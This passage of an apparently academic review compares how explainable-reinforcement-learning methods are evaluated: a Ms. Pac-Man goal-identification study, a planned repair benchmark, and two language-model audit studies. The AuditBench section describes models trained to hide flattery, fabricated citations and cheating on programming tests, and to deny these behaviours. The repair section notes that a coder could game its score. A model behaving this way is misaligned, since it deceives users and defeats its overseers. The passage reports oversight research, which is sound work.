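|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the agent do now? | Says little about plans that take hundreds of actions |
| Goal | Which of these goals is the agent pursuing? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next few steps? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to act differently? | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
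| Time taken | (Recorded alongside the other questions) | Very noisy |

Each question also limits what the explanation may contain. "The car is about to brake" can't be used in a test of predicting the next action, because it gives the answer away. A counterfactual explanation has the same problem in a counterfactual test. A method can therefore be excluded from the test that matches its purpose, which makes it harder to compare all methods on one measure.

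For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team does, how long it takes, and how often its members get in each other's way. A team may do well without explanations, so they recommend that every study include a comparison group that gets none. They suggest that this group could instead see a plain description of the agent's next action.

### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

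Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the goal test. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people then saw game situations with explanations and picked the agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation:

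- a video of the agent playing on from a similar situation in its training
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the agent's next action.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The table counts an answer as confident if the participant chose either of the top two of five levels:

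| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rating for understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although they got far more answers right with the video. They gave the expected rewards their lowest rating, although these came second for accuracy. People's confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 48 answers they gave with the most confidence after reading about the next action, only 21% were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

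The saliency map did no better than the sentence about the next action, which is close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. For all four goals, the most common answer with the saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen the network uses for a given goal differ from the parts people think matter. If so, reading the map more carefully wouldn't help.

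Accuracy also differed widely between the goals, which the averages don't show. When shown the expected rewards, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. When shown the next action, people recognised the agent trained to survive 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers with this explanation, so much of that success came from favouring one option.

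The video was also the only explanation that showed the agent playing. No group watched ordinary footage, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from choosing a similar situation. Towers and colleagues report other weaknesses, including agents that sometimes played badly, participants who found the survey confusing, and no checks that people were paying attention. They present the task as a simulation of debugging, but the agents had no planted faults and nobody had to repair anything, so the results are better evidence about describing a policy than about debugging it.

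### Repair as a test

Rachum and colleagues published the design of their repair benchmark, EvalXRL, in August 2026. Each trial would go as follows:

1. Put a malfunction into an agent by changing its training code or its environment.
2. Give the agent to a *coder*, a language model that can read the code, run experiments and retrain the agent.
3. Give the coder one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly, as people did with ASQ-IT.
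4. Measure the repaired agent's performance in a separate copy of the environment that the coder can't alter.

The plan includes nine malfunctions in three environments: a grid with treasures, a data centre's cooling system, and traffic lights. Some are errors in the code or settings, such as the low discount factor. Others occur even though the code is correct, as when a cooling agent is trained on summer weather and used in winter.

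The *repair score* is the share of the lost performance that the coder recovers:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

$P_{\text{broken}}$ is the performance of the faulty agent, $P_{\text{post}}$ its performance after the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ that of an agent without the malfunction. Clipping turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. If the faulty agent earns 2 and the clean one 10, the results might be:

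| What the coder receives | Return after repair | Before clipping | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explanation A | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explanation B | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Description of the fault | 9.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The coder recovers half of the loss without any explanation, so explanation A accounts for only the additional 0.25. Explanation B leads the coder to make the agent worse, but clipping gives it the same score as a repair that changes nothing. Rachum and colleagues plan to report the unclipped figures as well and use them to look for harm.

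The last row is a control in which the coder is told the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect the coder to do well but not always perfectly, because it still has to fix the fault. Any shortfall from a perfect score would show how much of the difficulty lies in the repair.

### No best method, and some that do harm

Rachum and colleagues predict that different methods will help with different faults. For example, one method might score 0.8 for reward clipping and 0.2 for a miscalibrated temperature sensor, while another scores 0.2 and 0.8. Both average 0.5, so neither is better overall. To test the prediction, they would shuffle the methods' names within each fault and check whether this pattern is stronger in the real scores than in the shuffled ones.

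If they are right, developers would need to know the fault to choose the best explanation, but they want the explanation to find the fault. In practice, they would have to try several methods. The standard version of EvalXRL provides only one at a time, although Rachum and colleagues suggest a later version that provides several and uses Shapley values to divide credit for the repair.

They also predict that at least one method will do significant harm with at least one fault. They expect this when an explanation confidently presents a true fact that isn't the cause of the problem. Suppose the sensor in a data centre reads 5°C too high. A correct explanation might be that the agent runs the fans because the temperature reading is high. A coder who concludes that the agent gives too much weight to temperature, and changes its rewards, will leave the faulty sensor in place and may make the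 cooling worse.

Finding such harm will probably take more than the planned minimum of six runs for each combination of method and fault. Four methods and nine faults make 36 combinations, and about two would look harmful by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if none were. Rachum and colleagues plan to correct for this, after which a single harmful combination would need a p-value of about 0.0014. One of the tests they propose, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a p-value below 1/64, or about 0.016, with six pairs of runs, and would need at least ten pairs to reach 0.0014. They intend to set the final number after a pilot.

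### What a repair score could miss

The test will be informative only if the faults are hard enough. A capable language model may notice a discount factor of 0.3 just by reading the code. If the coder scores 0.95 without an explanation, no method can add more than 0.05. Some coders may also have seen similar bugs in their training data. Rachum and colleagues plan to check for this and to add new combinations of faults.

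As the benchmark is described, a coder could also get a high score without understanding the agent, by throwing away the faulty training code and writing a new version. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method might raise the score by bypassing understanding, and that one that does not help with repair may still be good for other purposes.

They argue that an explanation that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person, but they are less certain that one that helps a model will also help a person. The first claim is plausible for text and numbers but doubtful for video, since a person may notice a frog hesitating in a clip that a coding model can't interpret. They suggest interviewing about 12 people with programming experience to see how well their results agree with the model's. The interviews would use Gyevnar and Towers's prediction measures, so any disagreement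 could come from using a different test as well as from using human readers.

Rachum and colleagues appear not to have published a pilot by early October 2026, so all of these predictions remain untested.

### Evidence from audits of language models

Two studies of language models have already run similar tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit to them. Another language model, the investigator, questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

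The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write many text openings and showed the investigator how the audited model continued them. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, the same technique gave no improvement, and in two thirds of runs the investigator never used it. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

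Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between finding evidence and using it the *tool-to-agent gap*. In one case, a model cheated on programming tests, and a tool correctly detected features related to programming problems. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that more capable ones may use the tools better.

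For a prediction test in *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model's decisions followed a hidden decision tree that used up to four of ten facts. Some models also learned to state their true rule, some to state a false one, and others learned no explanation. Another language model saw ten of each model's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool for inspecting that model's internals, and predicted the rest.

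When the models stated their true rule, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave a false explanation or none, tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each fact raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several more elaborate tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the question, not which ones determined the answer. A study that didn't compare the tools with asking the model could easily have credited a tool with information the model would have given if asked.

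### Trade-offs in the measurements

A surrogate can usually be made more faithful by making it larger, as with Bewley and Lawry's trees, but their measurements don't show how much harder the larger trees were to read. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring readability when they tested how well people could use a decision path in two wordings. Saulières describes a 2021 proposal by Rosenfeld to report a surrogate's simplicity alongside its loss of performance. This would show how much performance is lost by using a shorter explanation, but only a test with readers can show whether the loss is worthwhile.

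Preference and accuracy can agree. In Ms. Pac-Man, people rated the video highest and also did best with it. But choosing a method by its ratings is risky. Someone who used ratings to choose between the next action and the expected rewards would pick the next action, which gave accuracy about six percentage points lower.

A tool with a poor average can still be the right one for a particular fault. In *AuditBench*, one tool gave the investigator summaries of long automated test conversations. This lowered its overall success from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect depended on the hidden behaviour:

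| Hidden behaviour | Found without summaries | Found with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The Ms. Pac-Man study has a similar case, an agent trained to lose a life, which behaves much as an agent might if a programmer had put a minus sign in front of the reward for surviving. People recognised this agent 50.5% of the time from the expected rewards and 45% of the time from the video, a difference that could be due to chance. They recognised the other three agents about 56% of the time from the video and 30% of the time from the expected rewards. A developer who suspects a wrong sign should therefore look at the expected rewards as well, even though the video is the better explanation on average.
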